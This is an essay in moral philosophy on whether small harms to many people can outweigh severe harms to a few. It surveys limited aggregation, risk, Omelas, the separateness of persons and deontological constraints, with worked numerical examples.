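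Larry Temkin, another philosopher, would question transitivity instead. He argued in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. The number of people who suffer each harm may matter most when two harms are nearly equal in severity, but the difference in severity may matter most when one is a death and the other a headache. We could then accept every step and still say that one death is worse than any number of headaches.

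The result is a cycle like Condorcet's, but within one person's judgement of what is better. A single objective is a ranking, so if Temkin is right, no single objective can cover all these harms. Such a cycle also makes it hard to decide what to do. Pummer imagines someone who can save one person from intense pain, many from moderate pain, or a great many from mild pain. Suppose moderate pain for many outweighs intense pain for one, mild pain for a great many outweighs moderate pain for many, and intense pain for one outweighs mild pain for a great many. Then each of the three choices seems wrong. Limited aggregation, which lets claims add up only against claims of similar strength, faces the same problem.

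Parfit mentioned a third possibility, accepting that the headaches are the worse outcome but denying that we must always prevent the worse outcome. The person who would die would still have the more urgent claim to our help. This view keeps both the steps and transitivity, but the ranking of outcomes no longer determines whom to help. Someone who holds it may have a single ranking of outcomes, but not one that everyone's choices should promote.

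### Tiny chances of death

*Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) sets out another argument, which Norcross gave in 1998. Suppose a deadly gas will either kill one person for certain or expose five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each. It seems better for the one person to die, since the alternative would kill five people on average and has less than a 1 percent chance of killing nobody. Now suppose that each of the five million has a day-long headache. Driving to a pharmacy for a painkiller carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it seems better for them all to go than to endure the headache. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

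This argument also relies on transitivity, so Temkin could reject it. It also requires ranking outcomes as better or worse, which some philosophers refuse to do. Tom Dougherty therefore wrote a version that concerns only what a person may do. A patient has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. One antidote will certainly save her but leave the headache. A second would stop the headache and save her life, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. Giving her the second antidote seems permissible, just as it seems permissible to drive a friend to the airport or serve a guest raw fish.

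If a doctor may give the second antidote to one patient, it seems she may give it to the next, who faces the same risk whatever happened to the first. After a billion patients, the chance that at least one has died is about 63 percent. After ten billion, it is above 99.99 percent. By then, the doctor will almost certainly have cured billions of headaches but let a few people die when she could have saved them. Dougherty argues that if it would be wrong to choose such a result outright, it would also be wrong to make it almost certain. So we cannot consistently allow the tiny risk and forbid trading a life for any number of headaches.

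We could allow the doctor to take the risk once but not ten billion times. Dougherty replies that the risks are independent. If ten people board a small lifeboat, each may make it more dangerous for the others, but curing one patient does not endanger the next. It would be odd to refuse someone the second antidote because of what the doctor had given to strangers. Or we could forbid the risk even once, but then nobody would be allowed to give a friend a lift or a kiss for the friend's own benefit, since both carry some risk of death.

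A more promising reply is that every patient has good reason to accept the gamble, whereas someone who will certainly die if we cure the headaches has no reason to agree. Dougherty rejects this reply because of another case, in which a billion people have swallowed the poison. We can make either a billion doses of the first antidote or a billion minus one doses of a perfect one that also cures the headache, and we will distribute the doses at random. Before we distribute them, the perfect doses are in everyone's interest, but one person is certain to die if we make them. Dougherty thinks it would be wrong to do so.

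His verdict is less secure than he suggests. If all billion people understood the gamble and wanted it, a planner who refused would be overruling everyone, as the maximin planner did when Ann and Ben wanted to toss a coin for the ration. But the reply has the awkward consequence that we may make the perfect doses as long as we don't know who will miss out, but may not make them once we learn that person's name, even though one person dies either way.

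In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar accepts that people may drive to a shop for popcorn despite a small risk of killing someone, and that enough such trips will eventually cause a death. He still holds that a ban on sacrificing a life to prevent many headaches can survive, and develops five principles for extending it to risky choices.

### A year for one person or a minute for everyone

Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, used a repeated choice that involves no risk. Suppose we think that giving one person another year of life is better than giving any number of people another minute each. In a community of a million people, we choose once for each person whether to give that person another year or everyone another minute.

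If we always choose the year, each person gets exactly one extra year. If we always choose the minutes, each person gets a million of them. A year contains 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600 minutes, so the result is

1,000,000 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 1.9 years.

Refusing to add up the minutes therefore shortens every community member's life by about eleven months. The same reasoning applies if each choice is between sparing one person a year of pain and sparing everyone a minute of it. But in a smaller community of 100,000, the minutes would add up to only about ten weeks each, so everyone would be better off with the year.

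A million minutes make almost two years, so each minute must be worth something when we know that the others are coming. This answers the objection that a minute is too trivial to count. A better objection is that the argument shows only that the whole series of choices is wrong, not that any one of them is. Taking fifty painkillers in an hour can be disastrous even if taking one is harmless. Defenders of the argument answer that the painkillers are dangerous only in combination, whereas each year and each minute has the same effect however often we make the choice.

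People's complaints differ even though the effects may be the same. A person who misses her year in the full series gets 1.9 years' worth of minutes in exchange. If we make the choice only once, she misses a year and gets one minute. The single choice resembles Kaldor's test, under which the winners could compensate the losers but never do. So it is reasonable to favour the minutes as a policy when everyone will take a turn, and the year when nobody else will. The drawback of this position is that we cannot judge a choice by its own effects alone, because we also have to know how many similar choices will follow and whom they will affect. That would be hard to find out in an emergency, but a health service usually can, because it makes the same kind of choice about the same population every year.

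Repetition also cannot show that headaches outweigh deaths unless someone would accept that trade within her own life. A person can have only so many headaches in a lifetime. If people would rather have that many than die young, a community that always saves the life will not leave its members worse off by their own standards. Dougherty's argument goes further, because someone who accepts a one-in-a-billion chance of death to cure a headache is trading at a rate of one death per billion headaches, more than anyone could have in a lifetime.

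### Feeding the hungry and improving everyone's meals

If Cal's injury was an accident, we can compare No plan with the Full plan without adding up different people's gains. Ann gains 8 units under the Full plan and Cal loses 7, and Ann's life under No plan is the worst anyone would have under either. Even someone who compares only individuals should therefore prefer the Full plan to No plan. But the Full plan beats the Partial plan only if Ann's and Ben's gains can be added together, because neither of them gains as much as Cal loses.

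The case for preventing starvation is similar to that for the Full plan over No plan. A starving person stands to lose as much as a patient who will die without an expensive treatment. If the same money could save either that patient or ten thousand people in a famine, we need only count equal harms equally to favor saving the ten thousand. A weighted lottery would choose them more than 99.9 percent of the time. Taurek would toss a coin if the money were his own, but even he could accept saving the ten thousand from a common fund if its members had agreed to that policy without knowing who would need help.

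Most of the 645 million people whom United Nations agencies counted as hungry in 2025 face chronic undernourishment, which is a serious harm but usually less severe than immediate death. Their relief can outweigh the patient's life only if we add up harms that are each less severe than his, though far more serious than headaches.

If five billion people who already eat well got a slightly better diet, none of them would gain anything comparable to a life, so the improvement could outweigh one death only under full aggregation, which lets benefits of any size add up. Repeating the choice would support the improvement if all five billion ran the same small risk of needing the rescue and thought the better food worth that risk. But the people who would get the better meals are mostly not the people who might starve, so however often we chose the meals, the losses would fall mostly on people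 who didn't benefit.

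## Can we add up only harms of similar severity?

Many people think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death but that no number of headaches can. Limited aggregation is consistent with both judgements. On this view, each person has a moral claim to be helped, and these claims can be added together only when weighed against claims of similar strength.

Scanlon and Kamm proposed early versions of this idea in the 1990s. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve developed it into a four-part rule that he named Aggregate Relevant Claims.

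- Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help, and claims compete if the rescuer can't satisfy them all.
- A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off that person would be without it.
- A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
- The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total strength of relevant claims.

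Voorhoeve bases relevance on what people may prefer for their own sake. A person may save herself from paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, but she may not let the stranger die to spare herself a mild migraine. Paralysis is therefore relevant when weighed against a death, and a migraine is not. Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* explains why the person with the migraine has no complaint. Even she, who may favour herself, would not have been permitted to put her own relief first, so she can hardly object when someone with no special concern for her doesn't either.

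Parfit replied to Taurek that David's permission to save himself doesn't extend to strangers. This reply has less force against Voorhoeve, who uses such a permission only to decide whether a claim enters the sum. One lost hand may count against one death, but the death still outweighs it.

*Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2017) proposes a test: whether one could sympathise with a person's wish to put her own claim ahead of the strongest competing one. It is unclear whether either test explains what people believe. *Partial Aggregation* (Kneer and Viehoff) reports three experiments, with 383 participants in total, which found the basic pair of judgements widespread. But where people drew the line on favouring themselves did not correlate significantly with which harms they counted when only strangers were at risk. That doesn't refute Voorhoeve's justification,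 since people can make sound judgements without knowing what supports them. The philosopher Victor Tadros thinks relevance needs no deeper justification.

The rationale has plausible implications for hunger. Most of us would allow a person to keep the food that spares her years of undernourishment, even if giving it up would save a stranger's life, so the claims of the chronically hungry count against a dying patient's. But nobody may let a stranger die for a slightly better dinner, so the five billion better meals do not count against the patient's claim.

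### Three groups in a circle

Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid losing a hand 30, and a claim to avoid a broken leg 10. Suppose also that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim it competes with. Then a lost hand counts against a death and a broken leg counts against a lost hand, but a broken leg does not count against a death.

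| The rescuer can prevent | Relevant totals | Rule's choice |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 death or 4 lost hands | 100 to 120 | The hands |
| 4 lost hands or 13 broken legs | 120 to 130 | The legs |
| 13 broken legs or 1 death | 0 to 100 | The death |

The rule's choices form a cycle.

If the rescuer can reach any one of the three groups, the legs don't count because a death is at stake, and she should save the hands because they outweigh the death by 120 to 100. If she can reach only the hands and the legs, she should save the legs. Adding the option of preventing the death, which she doesn't take, changes her choice between the other two. This violates a condition on choices that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from Arrow's condition of the same name.

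Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that the new option matters because it makes it possible to save a dying person. It would be disrespectful to let that person die in order to prevent broken legs, but not in order to prevent lost hands. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds such replies convincing, and adds that even utilitarians can face cycles in what they ought to choose. Suppose three people might receive a prize. Everyone else would be happiest if the first person won and least happy if the third did, but the third would be devastated to lose to the first. A utilitarian may then have to choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

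Utilitarians can restore a ranking by treating "the first wins and the third is devastated" as a different outcome from "the first wins against the second". Defenders of limited aggregation can likewise say that healing legs when the dying person could have been saved is a different outcome from healing legs when he could not. But Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve two problems that his cyclic pattern of choice creates.

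### When a group contains different harms

In the cases so far, everyone in a group faces the same harm, which is rare in practice. A food programme may save some people from starvation, others from stunted growth and many more from mild discomfort.

Adding the same claim to both sides of a choice can reverse the verdict. In the choice between legs and hands, the side with thirteen legs beats the side with four hands by 130 to 120. If we add one dying person to each side, the legs stop counting because they are now weighed against a death, but the hands still count. The side with the legs then loses by 100 to 220.

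Tomlin showed that the rule has a more basic problem, which is that it is ambiguous when groups are mixed. Under Anchor by Competition, we compare each claim with the strongest one on the opposite side, and under Anchor by Strength, with the strongest one on either side. Both versions lead to the flip, and each also has its own defect.

Suppose a death counts for 100, a lost hand for 30 and a broken leg for 10. With one death on side A and four lost hands on side B, B wins by 120 to 100. Then three people with broken legs join A and a billion people with broken legs join B. Under Anchor by Competition, the three broken legs on A's side count because the strongest claim opposing them is a lost hand, but the billion on B's side don't because they oppose a death. A therefore wins by 130 to 120. This breaks the principle that equal claims deserve equal weight in deciding whom to save, and it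 is hard to believe that three broken legs could decide the case for A while a billion on the other side count for nothing.

Anchor by Strength avoids this, since a broken leg counts on both sides or on neither. But suppose a lifeboat crew is heading for thirteen people with broken legs instead of four who will each lose a hand, and then learns that a dying person is with the thirteen. That death is now the strongest claim on either side, so the legs stop counting, and the four hands, at 120 in total, outweigh the dying person's 100. In Tomlin's version, the crew's ethics adviser then tells them to turn the boat around. This violates his Principle of Addition, which holds that adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth saving. We also can't defend the result as a way of respecting the dying person, because the crew turns away from him as well as from the thirteen it could have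 saved with him.

We might try to fix the rule by counting any claim that is at least as strong as another relevant claim. Tomlin shows that the problem then arises in a different case. Suppose a death has a weight of 100 and a broken leg a weight of 10. One death takes priority over thirteen broken legs, but now add a person with a broken leg to the dying person's side. Her claim is relevant because it competes with equally strong ones, so all the broken legs now count, and the thirteen outweigh the other side by 130 to 110. The dying person loses his life because her claim was added to his side. Tomlin fears that no anchoring rule can satisfy both principles.

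### Splitting and merging groups

Some philosophers responded by giving up a single test for the whole choice. *Relevance Rides Again?* (Van Gils and Tomlin 2020) gives a precise version of this approach, called Sequential Claims-Matching. We first match the strongest claims against relevant claims on the other side, then repeat this with the claims that remain, so the loss of a leg can still count against the loss of a hand even if it can't count against a death.

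Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every such view faces a dilemma. Suppose side A has one death and side B has a thousand broken legs, and A wins. Now add a hundred lost hands to A and four to B. If we match the death first, B's four hands outweigh it. We then compare A's hundred hands, worth 3,000, with B's thousand legs, worth 10,000, and B wins. The added hands make A lose, even though A gained 25 times as many as B.

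If we insist that A should still win, we must accept that two groups that lose separately can win when combined. The table splits the same claims in two ways.

| Split | From side A | From side B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 death | 4 hands | B |
| First | 100 hands | 1,000 legs | B |
| Second | 1 death | 1,000 legs | A |
| Second | 100 hands | 4 hands | A |

Limited aggregation favours B in both halves of the first split and A in both halves of the second. Whichever side we save in the combined case, our choice contradicts the result of one of the splits. Steuwer and Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, both conclude that no version of limited aggregation can avoid this contradiction. Full aggregation avoids it because a sum doesn't depend on how we group the claims.

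Hart thinks the consequence is acceptable. The better football team isn't always the one with the better player in each position, because some players do more for their side together than apart. Claims also interact, since broken legs that competed only with hands before the merger compete with a death after it. Hart finds the other result indefensible, because A loses after gaining more claims of the same kind than B, even though the claims added to A are better than those added to B in one respect and worse in none.

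Horton objected that a tiny physical difference could then decide who lives. Suppose a rescuer faces two pairs of buttons, one for each half of the first split. If her arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, she would make two separate choices and save side B's people each time. If her arms were slightly longer, she could press both of side A's buttons together, and that would be permissible. Hart answers that reach is irrelevant. The rescuer faces two decisions if she is free to choose either button in each pair, and one decision if one press rules out another.

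This deals with the arms, but the answer can still depend on how someone groups the choices. Hart imagines hospital administrators merging the wards, so that treating some patients means treating everyone now grouped with them. The merger changes which patients the hospital should treat, though nobody is any sicker. Likewise, a government that voted on hunger and health measures together could have reason to reject measures that it should have passed separately. Whoever assembles the package therefore has some of the power that the person setting the order of votes had in Condorcet's assembly.

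### What the revisions cost

Steuwer's own view, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, combines matching with a veto. We balance the strongest claims first, using only claims relevant to one another. But a person with a strong claim can veto counting any type of claim too weak to be relevant to hers, if counting it would mean she isn't saved. In Horton's case, the dying person vetoes counting the legs, and side A wins. In the lifeboat case, counting the broken legs helps the dying person, so he has no reason to veto it, and the boat stays on course.

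The drawback is that weak claims can count when they favour the person with most at stake but not when they oppose her. Steuwer also accepts a version of the flip. Suppose one death and three broken legs are weighed against four hands. The legs count in the dying person's favour, so her side wins by 130 to 120. If we add one death to each side, the dying person on the side with the hands vetoes the legs, and that side wins by 220 to 200. Steuwer argues that this is an important change, because the broken legs, if counted, would now decide that a dying person goes without help.

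Hart objects that Steuwer's view still faces a version of the problem about unequal additions, and the invented strengths suggest how. A thousand legs outweigh a hundred hands. Suppose two dying people join the side with the legs and one joins the side with the hands. That one person can veto the legs, which leaves a total strength of 200 on the first side against 3,100 on the other. The side with the legs now loses, even though it gained twice as many deaths. That seems much harder to justify than the flip.

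Hart prefers to match each claim with the closest relevant claim. In Horton's case, we then match B's four hands with four of A's hands instead of with the death, so nothing outweighs the death and A wins. When we add a death to both sides of the choice between legs and hands, we match the two deaths with each other and still save the legs, so adding the deaths no longer reverses the choice. Hart also argues that this gives people better explanations, because it is more respectful to tell someone that we let her lose a hand to save other people's hands than to tell her that we did it to save their fingers.

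But if matched deaths drop out completely, a trivial harm may decide who is saved. Kamm imagines a doctor who can save only one of two dying people, where saving the first would leave enough medicine to cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives. Kneer and Viehoff found that judgement as robust among their participants as the judgements that motivate limited aggregation. Steuwer's veto explains it, while Hart's matching, at least in outline, seems to let the sore throat break the tie. Some philosophers, including Campbell Brown, would accept that. Those who agree with Kamm already accept a small flip of their own, because they think a doctor with only the sore throat to treat should treat it, but that the sore throat stops mattering when a death is added to each side.

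Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes the more modest view that we should do whatever has the best outcome, unless somebody has a much stronger claim than anyone whose interests conflict with hers. If the best outcome is the one with the largest sum, and "much stronger" means more than four times as strong, this also avoids the flip, since the legs' side wins by 230 to 220. But in this simple form, the protection is easy to lose. Preventing one death takes priority over preventing a thousand broken legs. If one lost hand is added to the legs' side, the dying person's claim is no longer much stronger than every claim against it, so the larger sum decides and the dying person loses by 100 to 10,030.

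Philosophers are still revising the view. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, develops a version for structurally complex cases, and Mann (2026), in a thesis summary, reports others that extend beyond simple choices and aim to avoid the shortcomings of Voorhoeve's rule. Mann also defends the judgements behind limited aggregation against the charge that nobody can reliably imagine billions of headaches. Even if that defence succeeds, it does not remove the cycle, which arose here with only eighteen people. Pummer has tried to combine limited aggregation with reasons that make an act permissible without requiring it, but *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025) concludes that reconciling the two will take more work than he suggests. A Manchester conference in September 2025 still listed as an open question whether the view is consistent or collapses into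 full aggregation or scepticism about adding up at all (PhilEvents, *Partial Aggregation*).

Of the repairs so far, Hart's matching seems to give up the least. It gives up an additive principle that every version must give up, and perhaps the verdict in the sore throat case. But it is still a principle for comparing groups, and it does not remove the cycle of hands, legs and death.

### Small chances of death

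All these versions assume that we know who will suffer which harm, but most public decisions change people's chances of being harmed. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines that we can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die.

Removing the risk saves 800 lives on average. But if we multiply the strength of a claim against death by the probability of dying, each New Yorker has a claim of only 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01, which is far too weak to count against a Texan's 100. If we instead treat each New Yorker's claim as a claim against death, it is strong enough to count, and we discount it for probability only when adding up the claims. The New Yorkers' claims then total 8,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000, compared with 10,000 for the Texans.

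Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, traces the difference to where we put the word "expected". In an ex ante version, we work out each person's expected harm and then decide which expected harms are close enough to count. In an ex post version, we decide which harms would be close enough in each possible result, and then average the totals. We should save the Texans under the ex ante version and the New Yorkers under Kowalczyk's ex post version. According to Francis, however, the New Yorkers' claims are also weak on many ex post views, because probably none of them will die.

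The ex ante approach has trouble with lotteries. Suppose that a random draw will condemn exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and that we can save either those 800 or one man called Ted. Before the draw, each New Yorker's claim is 0.01 and Ted's is 100, so the approach implies that we should save Ted. Francis thinks this is plainly wrong, and it is hard to disagree. Johann Frick, who defends the approach, adds separate reasons to promote well-being, which can favour saving the 800. Francis replies that if those reasons give the right answers in all such cases, the ex ante claims are unnecessary. Steuwer discounts claims only for objective risk, meaning chance in the world rather than ignorance. Victims whose fate is already fixed then keep their full claims even if nobody knows who they are, but people whose fate depends on a truly random draw do not.

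The ex post approach has trouble with risks that everyone would accept. Suppose that a vaccine protects a hundred million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and gives each child an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. If the disease has a strength of 10, each child avoids a loss of 10 and takes on an expected loss of 0.0001. But about a hundred children will die, and the disease isn't severe enough to be weighed against their deaths. The ex post approach therefore seems to forbid a vaccine that is in every child's interest beforehand. Rüger's version, which compares the strongest complaint we should expect against each option, has the same problem. Francis finds the objection persuasive but not decisive, because the vaccine turns out to be against the interests of the children who die.

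Francis argues that small risks of death must count as relevant when weighed against a certain death, and calls his alternative "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance". Any such view must limit when a remote risk can exclude other claims from consideration. If only the severity of the possible harm mattered, a one-in-a-billion chance of death for one person could prevent us from curing a billion headaches.

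In Kowalczyk's own puzzle, which doesn't depend on how much risk people will tolerate, a captain with medicine is lost in fog and has an equal chance of being in each of three places. One person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million on island C will each lose a finger. Losing an arm is serious enough to weigh against a death, and losing a finger is serious enough to weigh against losing an arm, but losing a finger is not serious enough to weigh against a death.

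| Nearer island | Farther island | Limited aggregation's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | C | C |
| C | A | A |

The captain can reach only the two islands in the row that applies, and people on the farther one suffer a stressful delay. Wherever the ship is, limited aggregation favours the farther island. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether the captain always heads for the farther island or always for the nearer one, and rescue from the nearer one comes without the delay, so all 1,001,001 of them would vote for the nearer island. The captain must either overrule everyone, as the ex post version of limited aggregation requires, or reject the choice that would be right in every possible location, as the ex ante version requires.

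Horton has raised related problems about risky decisions made in sequence. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problems arise without risk, and blames them on principles about how choices at different times should fit together. This is a reasonable defence against Horton's problems, but it doesn't apply to Kowalczyk's case, because the captain decides only once.

How we treat risk could matter more for hunger than exactly where we draw the line between relevant and irrelevant harms. Suppose a grain reserve lowers each of ten million people's risk of dying in a famine by one in ten thousand. It saves a thousand lives on average, but on the ex ante approach we should instead rescue one person who would otherwise be certain to die. The same issue affects longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. Curran (2025) argues that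 the case for longtermism from beneficence depends on aggregation and conflicts with plausible doubts about it.

### What this does to a single ranking

The cycle rules out a single objective. Suppose all eighteen people exist in every case, and in each case the rescuer can reach only two of the three groups. Her options are then always two of the same three outcomes, and no ranking can put saving the hands above preventing the death, saving the legs above saving the hands, and preventing the death above saving the legs. The flip by itself doesn't rule out a single objective, because adding a dying person to each side produces new outcomes, and a ranking need not value them as the sum of independent parts.

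We can restore a ranking by including the available options in the description of each outcome. But if we may always do this, some ranking will fit any pattern of choices, however foolish. The ranking then can't guide our decisions, because it records ones we have already made on other grounds, such as respect for the person left to die.

Other views keep one fixed ranking and give severe harms overriding weight. We could draw a line at a strength of 20, so that harms above it add up with one another, but no number of harms below it can outweigh even one above it. Four hands would then outweigh a death, and both the hands and the death would outweigh any number of legs. This avoids a cycle because legs never outweigh hands. But one person's harm of strength 21 would outweigh harms of strength 19 to a million people. Giving death infinite weight is worse, as Steuwer points out, because two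 deaths would then be no worse than one, and no number of slightly lesser harms could outweigh a death.

Capping the total weight of small harms avoids a sharp line. Suppose the first broken leg counts for 10 and each further one counts for 80 percent as much as the one before. The total stays below 50 however many legs are broken, so they can never outweigh a death. But the fifty-first leg adds only about 0.00014, so curing one person's bruise that counts for 1 would matter more than healing that leg. If similar caps apply to severe harms, we eventually have almost no reason to save one more person from serious disability. Steuwer is right to find this implausible, because the last person to need help has as much to lose as the first.

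Limited aggregation may still be right about whom we should help. Voorhoeve's rule is about choices, and Rüger distinguishes the best outcome from the outcome we should bring about, a possibility that Parfit also mentioned. Someone can therefore rank every outcome by total welfare without always promoting the best one, and can refuse to let a patient die to provide five billion better meals.

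## May one person be made to bear a severe cost for everyone's benefit?

Under limited aggregation, no number of better dinners can outweigh a dying patient's claim, but the claims of a thousand other dying people can. If maiming Cal would save a thousand people from starvation, their claims are all relevant, and together they far outweigh his. Many people would still say that nobody may maim him. They are relying on a constraint, and its defenders have to explain what it forbids and whether saving enough lives could override it.

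### The child in Omelas

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his devout brother Alyosha about a five-year-old girl whose parents beat her and shut her in a freezing outhouse all night. He asks Alyosha to imagine designing a world in which everyone is happy in the end, on condition that he tortures one such child to death. Alyosha says he would not agree to design it, and that he cannot believe people would accept happiness on those terms.

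The American philosopher William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), imagined millions of people kept permanently happy on the condition that one "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" live in lonely torture. He thought we might be tempted, but would feel at once how hideous it would be to enjoy happiness we had knowingly accepted on those terms.

In Le Guin's 1973 story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, the bargain is already in place. The people of Omelas are intelligent, peaceful and happy. A child of nearly ten sits naked in a locked room the size of a broom closet, living on half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day. Everyone in the city knows that the child is there and that their health, harvests and friendships depend on its misery. If anyone brought the child out and comforted it, the city would lose all of this within the day. The terms forbid even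 a kind word. Most young people who see the child are horrified, then slowly persuade themselves that it is too damaged to enjoy freedom. A few walk out of the city, each alone, and never return.

Knapp (1985), in *The Morality of Creation*, counts James as an opponent of utilitarianism, but James's lecture is more ambiguous. He used the lost soul to make the psychological point that some moral feelings don't come from experience of pleasure and pain. Later in the lecture he denied that there are any absolute evils and recommended satisfying as many demands as possible. Millions of people demanding happiness would seem to outnumber one soul demanding release. James could answer that the millions' revulsion at the bargain is also a demand, and counts against accepting it. But then the victim is safe only while enough people remain revolted, and in Omelas most people get used to the bargain.

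According to Crooked Timber's *Psychomyths and Thought Experiments* (2018), neither Dostoevsky nor Le Guin presents the horror as a violation of the child's rights. Readers can share the horror and still disagree about whether the bargain is wrong and, if so, why.

### What happens if the terms change

The citizens of Omelas know for certain that the bargain works, the child never agreed to it, and they have no other way to stay happy. In a 2016 afterword, Le Guin called these terms "the rule of this game". She also described the stakes differently, writing that if anyone rescued the child, everyone else would begin to suffer as hopelessly as the child does now.

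That makes the case for leaving the child there much stronger. A rescue would save one person but put thousands in the same condition. Under maximin this would be no better, because the worst-off person would fare as badly as before, and under leximin it would be worse. Anyone who counts equal harms equally would also judge it worse, without having to add up small benefits. Only a constraint could then require the citizens to free the child. In the original story, the citizens would lose their happiness but might not become as wretched as the child, so someone who doubts that many smaller losses can outweigh a great one could object to leaving the child there without appealing to a constraint.

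Nobody making a real decision has the citizens' certainty. Suppose that planners maim Cal and the food then arrives only with probability p. If it fails to arrive, Ann, Ben and Cal are left with 1, 2 and 2. The expected total is

20p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 15p.

This is higher than the Partial plan's 18 only if p is above 13/15, about 87 percent. A utilitarian who is 80 percent sure should therefore tax Cal instead of maiming him. The people who estimate p may be the ones who expect to eat, which would give them a motive to overestimate it.

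Knapp objects that the bargain in Omelas violates logic as well as decency, since there is no reason a child's suffering should make anyone happy. The objection doesn't settle whether the bargain would be right in that imagined city, but it is a good reason not to base policy on the story. The remedies for hunger that FAO lists don't require such a sacrifice, so governments can reject it without deciding whether it could ever be right.

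### Separate lives

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians extend to society a principle that makes sense only within one life. It can be rational to have a painful operation for better health, because the person who suffers the pain will enjoy the health. Utilitarians treat society the same way, as if one person's gain made up for another's loss. But Cal doesn't enjoy Ann's dinner, so her gain doesn't make up for his loss.

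Nozick (1974) went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, arguing that there is no social entity that accepts a sacrifice for its own greater good. He held that there are only different people, each with one life, and that sacrificing one for the rest uses that person for others' benefit. His book opens with the claim that "Individuals have rights" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*).

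Nozick also invented the utility monster, the creature that critics of Harsanyi's theorem feared would get everything. Essential Scholars (2022) presents it as part of his case that utilitarianism leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose a thousand people have one loaf each, and a loaf raises its owner's welfare from 0 to 1. The monster also starts at 0 but would gain 100 from every loaf. Moving all the loaves to the monster raises total welfare from 1,000 to 100,000, so a planner who maximizes the total would do it and let the thousand people starve.

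Parfit replied in 1984 that we cannot really imagine such a creature, because its life would have to go millions of times better than anyone's we know. This is a fair reason to be wary of our reaction to the monster, but not of our reaction to Omelas, where the benefits go to many people whose happiness is easy to imagine.

A different reply is to give priority to the worse off. If the planner adds up square roots, taking a loaf from its owner lowers the total by 1. The monster's first loaf adds 10, but each later one adds less, and the twenty-sixth adds only about 0.99. The planner therefore stops after 25 loaves and leaves 975 people with theirs. Brink (1993) argues that a utilitarianism that gives priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. Such a view answers much of Rawls's complaint about who gets what, but it doesn't answer Nozick's, because 25 people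 still lose their bread to the monster, and adding up square roots also ranked the Full plan above taxing Cal.

Norcross replies that every policy trades one person's interests against another's. If a government raises the speed limit, drivers get home sooner and a few more people die. If it keeps the limit low, millions of drivers lose time so that those few can live, and nobody compensates the drivers. Under Rawls's own principle, the government would tax Cal to feed Ann, and feeding her would not compensate him either. If a policy were wrong whenever the winners' gains failed to compensate the losers, the Partial plan would be wrong too, and so would almost everything else governments do.

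Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, finds two claims behind the appeal to the separateness of persons. The first, which he considers untenable, is that harms and benefits to different people can't be added up to make an outcome better or worse. The second is that such sums don't settle what we ought to do. Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes, and he argues that the second claim depends on distinctions whose importance almost all of them deny. He concludes that the separateness of persons poses no special threat to their view.

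Norcross seems right that the separateness of persons alone doesn't protect Cal, and that Cal's defenders need a further distinction, such as the one between killing and letting die. Consequentialists reject that distinction, but their rejection isn't evidence against it.

In *Separate people have independent value* (2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell turns the objection against those who make it. He argues that five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, and that anyone who denies this fails to value each of them separately. This is a good argument against Taurek, who thought that a rescuer could ignore the numbers. It shows why each extra victim matters, but it doesn't show that we may torture one person to save the others.

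### What a constraint forbids

Norcross describes two cases from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In one, a rescuer can save either five people drowning in one place or one person drowning somewhere else. In the other, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Saving the five leaves one person dead in both cases, but most people would do it in the first and refuse in the second. On one account, the constraint forbids doing harm but is much less strict about allowing it.

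A common defence of this account is that people's bodies belong to them. The person on the road asks only to be left alone, while the five need help. If anyone could kill him whenever that would save more lives, he would have little say over his own body.

Critics reply that allowing harm can be just as bad as doing it. In *A Normative Ethical Dilemma*, an online discussion of Omelas that Bob Ross (2023) started, another participant imagined a man in a rowing boat who wishes a drowning stranger luck and rows on, whistling. He seems about as wicked as someone who pushed the stranger in. But this rower could have saved the stranger without sacrificing anything. If he had been rowing to save five others, he would have been justified in leaving the stranger, but it is much less clear that he would have been justified in pushing the stranger in to save them.

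But this account also forbids things that many people accept. Suppose a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Turning the tram is an act that kills someone, yet most people think it is permissible. But they do not think a surgeon may cut up a healthy visitor to get organs for five patients.

On another account, the difference is that the surgeon uses the visitor as a means. The surgeon needs the visitor, since the patients would have died if he had stayed at home. The person on the side track contributes nothing, since the five would have been just as safe if the track had been empty. The American philosopher Warren Quinn thought that using people is especially hard to justify because those who do it benefit from the victim's presence and treat him as if he existed for their purposes.

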